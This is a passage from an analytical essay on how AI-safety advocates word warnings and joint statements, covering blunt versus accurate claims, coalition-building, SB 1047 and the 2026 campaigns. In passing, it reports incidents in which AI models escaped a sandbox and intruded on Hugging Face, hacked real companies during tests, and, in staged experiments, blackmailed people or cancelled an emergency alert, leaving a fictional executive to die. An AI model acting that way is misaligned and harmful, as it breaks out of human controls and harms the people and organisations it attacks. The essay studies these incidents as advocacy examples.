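Yudkowsky believes that the danger is extreme and that he should say so. "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist", he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. He accepted that his bluntness might put some people off, but said that someone, at some point, "just has to say what's actually happening".

Honesty is a good argument for blunt warnings. An engineer who expects a bridge to collapse should say that it will probably collapse. Saying only that there are open questions about its long-term performance would mislead the public about what the engineer believes. Some advocates think their own side misleads officials in this way when it talks to them about biological weapons, because that sounds respectable, while privately worrying more about losing control of AI. Even if every statement in such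 a briefing were accurate, the officials would still get the wrong idea of what the speaker fears.

Waiting for stronger evidence may also be a mistake. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejected many of Yudkowsky's arguments but agreed with him about this. He thought dangerously capable systems could plausibly exist soon, and that experts probably would not reach a strong consensus until those systems already posed a serious risk each year. There might never be a "fire alarm" that everyone recognised. If so, advocates who wait until their evidence satisfies every engineer will speak too late to prevent a disaster.

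Politicians and voters are also busy, and carefully qualified warnings compete for their attention with plain demands about taxes and hospitals. Public speakers often simplify. "Smoking kills" is a fair warning even though many smokers die of something else, and a doctor who recited the relative risks for each disease would probably persuade fewer people to quit. Some advocates argue that overconfidence mainly damages their credibility with technical experts, whose approval matters less than the public's or the government's.

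That last argument is weaker than the others, because governments ask technical experts for advice. The trust experiments also suggest that advocates can give a numerical range without losing much trust, since readers who saw a range trusted the source almost as much as readers who saw a single number. But those experiments didn't measure whether anybody acted on a warning. Hedging might preserve trust and still make a government less likely to act.

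Blunt warnings can also be hard to test. Albergotti found Yudkowsky and Soares' book thought-provoking but complained that there was "really no way to disprove it". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar objection to the book's main chapter on misalignment, which devotes more than 1,400 words to an imaginary AI company but presents almost no experimental research. A parable can explain an argument to people who would never read a technical paper, but engineers also need to know what observation would count against the argument.

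### Blunt conclusions and loose facts

A warning can be blunt without being inaccurate. An advocate can say "I think this technology will probably kill us" without making the loose factual claim that "half of AI researchers expect extinction." Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title of their book. The three technically informed reviews discussed earlier criticized the book's inferences, but none based an objection on a factual mistake.

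Speakers also have to be honest about how confident they are. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill us all can say so plainly, but the same statement is misleading from someone who puts the chance at 10%. People with lower estimates can still be blunt. One critic of the book put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, far below Yudkowsky's estimate, and called even that figure "totally fucking insane". He pointed out that, on his estimate, a person was much more likely to die this way than in a car accident. Few engineers would call that warning timid, and they can see exactly how much risk he is claiming.

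Sometimes the accurate version is hardly any longer than the inaccurate one. Albergotti's article originally said that 5% of AI researchers believed the technology would lead to extinction. Semafor corrected this to say that experts had given extinction a median chance of 5%. The figure was the middle estimate of the whole group, not the share of researchers who expected extinction.

A blunt warning is harder to keep accurate once other people retell it. In *Time*, Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to destroy illegal data centres by airstrike to enforce an international ban on dangerous AI training, even at some risk of nuclear war. A LessWrong commenter broadly sympathetic to AI safety later wrote that Yudkowsky had raised the possibility of "nuking" data centres. The commenter changed the word to "bombing" after another reader objected that Yudkowsky had never recommended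 nuclear strikes. If a friendly and well-informed reader can make that mistake, a hostile one easily can too. Advocates who say something shocking should therefore expect a less accurate version to reach more people than the original.

### A ten-word rewrite

Headlines leave less room for precision than almost any other kind of writing, so they are a good test of whether a warning can be both accurate and forceful. The following sentence combines the claims in several news reports about the Gemini incident of May 2026:

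"Google's Gemini escaped its sandbox and hacked three real companies."

The sentence is wrong about the escape, since a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. This version corrects it in the same number of words:

"Testers accidentally left Gemini online, and it hacked three companies."

Correcting the error means giving up the image of a machine breaking out of its cage. That image is useful to an advocate who wants to argue that AI can defeat the barriers people build around it, but this incident never supported that argument. The advocate should instead cite the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's models did break out of a sandbox.

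The corrected account keeps the most newsworthy fact, that an AI model hacked three companies during a test. It also makes a more persuasive case for government inspection of AI laboratories than the original did, because it puts the blame on human carelessness, which an inspector might catch, and because a security engineer can readily believe it.

It still omits Google's explanation that the model took the real websites for part of the test. This matters if the advocate wants to show that models will knowingly attack real targets. The Mythos 5 intrusion is a better example of a model disregarding the evidence in front of it, and it also fits into ten words:

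"Claude hacked real systems despite evidence that they weren't simulated."

An engineer might ask why the model would have thought they were simulated, and the advocate would have to explain that Anthropic had told it so. That explanation makes the model look less malicious, but the advocate never claimed it was malicious.

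## How the wording of claims shapes alliances

An advocate writing alone can choose the most accurate words available, but the organisers of a joint statement need words that hundreds of other people will sign. They can make a claim exact enough for experts with different politics to defend, or they can choose a phrase loose enough for each signer to interpret differently. Either method can produce a long list of names, so the list alone doesn't show which one the organisers used.

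### Shared words and different meanings

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, called the looser kind of coalition a "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018 he had long, informal conversations with about thirty people, mostly academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". He remembered 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and sensing where one's limbs are. Most people were surprised to hear what the others had said. Yet nearly all agreed that consciousness was valuable, because each used the word for some experience they valued in themselves.

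Critch calls a coalition built on a word that its members understand differently a "conflationary alliance". It grows because its members misunderstand one another, and they tend to resist defining the word because a definition would split the coalition. Suppose 1,000 people support "safe AI", of whom 400 are thinking of biased hiring software, 350 of cyberattacks and 250 of extinction. An organiser who defines "safe" as "unlikely to cause extinction" may be left with 250 supporters.

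Critch's evidence is weak. He reconstructed the conversations from memory and had discouraged people from answering with near-synonyms such as "awareness", which may best describe what they all had in mind. One reviewer found the concept useful but marked the post down for its misleading method. Critch suggested that "safety" and "alignment" might be conflated in the same way, but gave no argument for this.

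Sociologists of science have an older and more favourable account of cooperation without agreement. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in a 1989 study of a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted data on how animals adapt to their surroundings, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They could all work with the same specimens because the director told the collectors exactly what to record and left them free to have their own reasons for doing it.

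A trapper who learned about the director's theories had no reason to stop delivering skins, but a member of a conflationary alliance may well leave after learning what the others mean. A practical test for a coalition on AI is therefore whether it would survive if every signer explained what they thought they had signed.

### Four joint statements

| Statement | What it called for | Range of signers | Main objection to the wording |
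|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Researchers, executives and the public, including Elon Musk | Nobody could say exactly which systems it covered |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Academics and the heads of leading AI companies | It proposed no action |
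| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Scientists, politicians of left and right, celebrities | It did not say who would judge the conditions |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Rejecting Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source developers, accelerationists | "Safe" and "self-serving regulation" can mean opposite things |

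The Future of Life Institute's open letter, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. That threshold was indefinite because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it. The list of signers briefly included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, although neither had signed.

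The organisers made a more damaging mistake with a citation. To support a sentence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", they cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on harms from existing large language models and the companies that build them. Its authors objected that it made no such argument, and they published a reply accusing the institute of distracting people from those harms. This is one of the clearest cases of a technical inaccuracy turning researchers who also wanted AI regulated into public critics. But they already rejected much of the institute's outlook and would probably not have signed the letter even if its citations had been accurate.

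Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement contained almost nothing for an engineer to correct, but it also committed its signers to very little. In November 2026 the center organised a statement against Anthropic.

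In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the first letter weakened the second. He writes that opponents have used it for years to claim that anyone worried about advanced AI must want an immediate pause. He declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at the time that it existed, and he now calls that reaction a mistake.

The October 2025 statement defined its target more precisely. The Future of Life Institute described superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which excluded existing chatbots. More than 32,000 people had signed by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under President Obama. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for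 AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gave the statement's conditions in its text but not in its headline.

Those conditions caused most of the argument. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to a ban that lasted until someone showed the technology to be safe, because he could not see how the research needed to show this would continue. He also feared that enforcing the ban would require a dangerously powerful global body. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement, was surprised because he had thought the organisers added the conditions to appeal to people like Ball.

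Tegmark replied that reformers had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a reasonable defence of stating a principle first, but it lets opponents supply whatever definition they find most alarming. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, falsely called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, even though he did not expect superintelligence soon and so had less reason than most to think the ban would stop anything.

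### "Not a safe AI company"

The MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026 had the strangest coalition of the four. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that Tegmark signed it alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *The MisAnthropic Statement* also lists Soares and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas that inspired much of the safety movement. Several signers belong to the engineering audience, including Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face.

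Soares and Heidy Khlaaf could agree that Anthropic is "not safe" while wanting it to do different things. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), complained in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the company does not act as its leaders' own beliefs about the danger of AI require. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, has made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the errors and misuse of today's chatbots.

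The charge that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" is even more ambiguous, because it can accuse the company of wanting too much regulation or too little. An accelerationist can take it to mean that Anthropic wants laws that would burden its competitors, while the Center for AI Safety, in its announcement, accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported, and helped to propose, an exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million in SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. This is evidence against the first reading because the exemption protects small rivals, but it doesn't show Anthropic's motives towards large ones.

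The organisers were also imprecise about their own part. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement, while Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the center's newsletter that the center had led it. "Joined" is true, but it makes the coalition sound more spontaneous than it was.

Still, this does not look like a pure conflationary alliance, because its signers knew they disagreed and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said so publicly. He said they shared a concern about the danger of a company that believes "its own dominance is the greater good", a specific objection that a libertarian and a safety researcher can both hold. The coalition would be under more strain if someone asked its members whether Anthropic should slow down, release its models' weights or submit to inspection. The coalition had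 little visible effect on investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, in the largest initial public offering on record.

### California's SB 1047

Lawyers as well as supporters scrutinize the wording of a bill. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. In its final form, the bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

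Many open-source developers opposed the bill, and some of their objections came from reading it closely. The early text set no minimum training cost and covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, so it might have applied to much smaller developers as training became cheaper. Wiener responded by adding the $100 million threshold. The early text also seemed to require developers to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, which is impossible. An amendment limited this duty to copies the developer controlled.

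Clearer wording would not have settled a harder disagreement over open models. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot stop strangers from retraining it to remove the safeguards, yet it might still have had to show that it took reasonable care against the harm they could do. Amendments made strangers responsible for the result if they spent more than $10 million on retraining, but removing safeguards costs far less than that. Supporters could argue that a developer who cannot prevent a catastrophe should not publish the weights.

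Other objections were wrong or out of date.

| Claim | Who made it | How it compares with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator, a start-up investor | False. The early bill threatened prosecution for perjury, which requires a knowingly false statement |
| A "kill switch" would make programmers fear that models they had downloaded would vanish | The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, August 2024 | A fair worry about the early text, but the amendment had already dealt with it |
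| Recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2023 | False |
| The bill asked companies only for testing they had already promised | Wiener | True of testing, but it leaves out the audits, the shutdown duty and the legal liability |

Andreessen Horowitz made the third claim, that the "black box" problem had been solved, in evidence to a British House of Lords committee before the bill existed. The problem is that nobody can fully explain why a neural network produces a given output, and in 2023 researchers could explain only small pieces of how a large language model worked. The firm used the claim to argue that open models were trustworthy, and that argument needed the claim to be true. Its other arguments for openness, such as allowing more outsiders to look for faults, did not. A safety advocate who claimed that researchers understood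 nothing about neural networks would also have been wrong, but by a smaller margin.

Wiener's summary left out conditions in the bill, as political summaries often do. An engineer who read the bill expecting only a testing requirement would have found much more, and might have wondered what else its supporters had left out. Some supporters also relied on claims about biological weapons that were based on studies without a comparison group.

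Newsom used none of the false claims when he explained his veto. He argued that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was objecting to the bill's text, but his objection differed from the developers' complaint that the bill was too broad.

The amendments to SB 1047 won over at least one sceptical AI developer. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for major changes, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted several of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols but does not include SB 1047's general duty of care. The narrower requirements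 helped SB 53 pass, and clearer drafting may have helped too.

The dispute over open models continued after both bills. Willison (2026), a software engineer, noticed that Anthropic had not signed a letter that year supporting models with published weights. Anthropic replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A company can consider such models risky without wanting to ban them, but both sides have often failed to distinguish the two positions.

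### AI ethics and AI safety

The stochastic parrots paper came from the AI ethics community. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the stereotypes that AI ethics and AI safety researchers have of each other. In these stereotypes, ethics researchers care about bias, inequality and exploited workers, while safety researchers care about a future machine that escapes human control. The paper's main purpose is to show that the two groups overlap and disagree internally, and that many people fit neither.

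Some of the hostility comes from the wording. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness, and it is inaccurate, because discrimination will not disappear in a few years. When people use "safety" only for extinction, they imply that a biased police system is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. "Misalignment" is a mild word for software that wrongly denies someone a job. A loose term can therefore repel people as well as attract them, if it seems to exclude their concern.

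The quarrel is also partly about facts. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers have accused safety advocates of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, drawing bad analogies with nuclear weapons, and making up the story of the drone that attacked its operator. The last charge is unfair, since the story came from an Air Force colonel, not a safety advocate. Safety researchers complain in turn that their critics prefer insults to arguments and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect", a description that has become harder to defend.

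More careful language would not end the dispute. Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and some to values, since one side gives more weight to people who are already disadvantaged and the other to the greatest number, including future generations. But the two sides often support the same policies. The paper recommends attention to "surprising validators", people whose unexpected support for a view helps the other side take it seriously. Torres's signature beside Soares's is a good example, although the two signed together only because they had a common opponent.

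### The campaigns of 2026

By 2026 many safety advocates had stopped relying on experts to persuade governments and were addressing the public directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online video creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects. ControlAI's videos had drawn about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million.

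Drew Spartz, a video creator, has said that his video about Anthropic's staged blackmail test flopped at first. He then found a detail deep in the research paper and changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million views. The new word was based on another of Anthropic's scenarios, in which many models cancelled an emergency alert and left a fictional executive to die. Anthropic had called that scenario extremely contrived, but the title had no room for that caveat.

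Spartz's story suggests that leaving out conditions can attract a huge audience. But it is one case, told by the person who made the change, and views do not show that anyone was persuaded. Even people who spread the message may not believe it. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Other campaigners want to build on grievances people already have. According to market research by the Seismic Foundation, the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below jobs and relationships. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), John Sherman of the AI Risk Network says advocates should seek out parents worried about their children and towns worried about data centres. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First calls such problems the "symptoms" and unaccountable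 power the disease.

This is an open attempt to unite people who have different reasons, so it doesn't depend on anyone being confused. The risk is that meeting a demand may satisfy only some of them. A town that stops a local data centre has got what it wanted, but a person worried about extinction has gained very little if the company builds somewhere else.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of posts in September that responded to the new campaigns by accusing safety groups of running a paid influence operation. He argues that industry insiders were amplifying the posts. Johnston is not neutral, since he runs a group that campaigns against AI companies, but he concedes that his own side is well funded too. A campaign's funding is a reason to check its claims, but it does not show that they are false.

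### Whether a movement needs engineers

If voters and customers have the most power over AI companies, it may be worth accepting a few errors that annoy engineers. McCoy argues that the safety cause will never match the industry's money unless it allies with groups that have their own power. Transformer points out that years of quiet work among experts had not produced the laws advocates wanted. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people, many with signs that only insiders would understand.

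The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its credibility with experts and the public's general support for regulation, and he fears that a badly run popular movement would squander both. He also fears that a coalition that takes up every complaint about AI might drop extinction risk from its demands in negotiations. McCoy replies that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that those laws will reflect the views of whichever groups take part.

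The history of nuclear testing gives each of them some support. Protests and public fear of radioactive fallout helped push governments towards the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake without inspections, and the two superpowers could not agree on those inspections.

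A treaty on AI would raise similar questions, such as how an inspector could tell that a data centre was secretly training a banned model, and engineers would have to answer them. The October 2025 statement makes this dependence explicit by calling for a ban that would end only with broad scientific consensus. A movement could win such a ban without engineers, but it would struggle to enforce it and could never agree to lift it.

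### Allies won and lost

The best evidence that wording matters to engineers is a comparison of the October 2025 statement with "Pacing the Frontier", the letter AI company employees signed in July 2026. *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gives a count of current staff who had signed the statement, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces one for the letter.

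| Company | Signed the October 2025 statement | Signed the July 2026 letter | Share of staff, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 199 | 1.9% |

The numbers rose from 15 to 1,095. The later letter's organisers asked for tools to slow AI development, not for a slowdown, and wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". Mowshowitz says these choices made the letter easy to sign for people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was or whether it was time to act.

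The most telling individual case is Ball, who had attacked the October statement because he could not see how anyone would carry it out. Nine months later, by then working at OpenAI, he signed the new letter. He explained that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, only that "we need a plan", which closely fits his earlier complaint.

But nobody can say how much of the increase came from more precise wording, because much else had changed. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face shortly before the letter appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it carried little risk, though about a quarter of the early signers still stayed anonymous. The organisers were recruiting employees, while the October campaign had aimed at everybody. The letter also asked for much less than a ban, and people sign modest requests more readily than drastic ones, regardless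 of how well they are written.

Parts of the letter were also imprecise. Soares went through it clause by clause and objected that "emerging risks" could mean models that hack companies now or machines that replace humanity later. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought the organisers were right to leave it that way. They had made the request exact but left the reasons vague, much as the Berkeley museum did with its trappers. Soares wanted the letter to open by admitting that experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation either at 2–20% or at over 90%. That would have been blunter but less accurate, since a quarter of the researchers in the 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

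The letter did gain support outside the industry. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it on August 4. In his statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he cited warnings "from the people building" AI tools and said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had "escaped their secure training environments" and hacked organisations on their own. That description fits OpenAI's models better than Anthropic's, which had not needed to escape.
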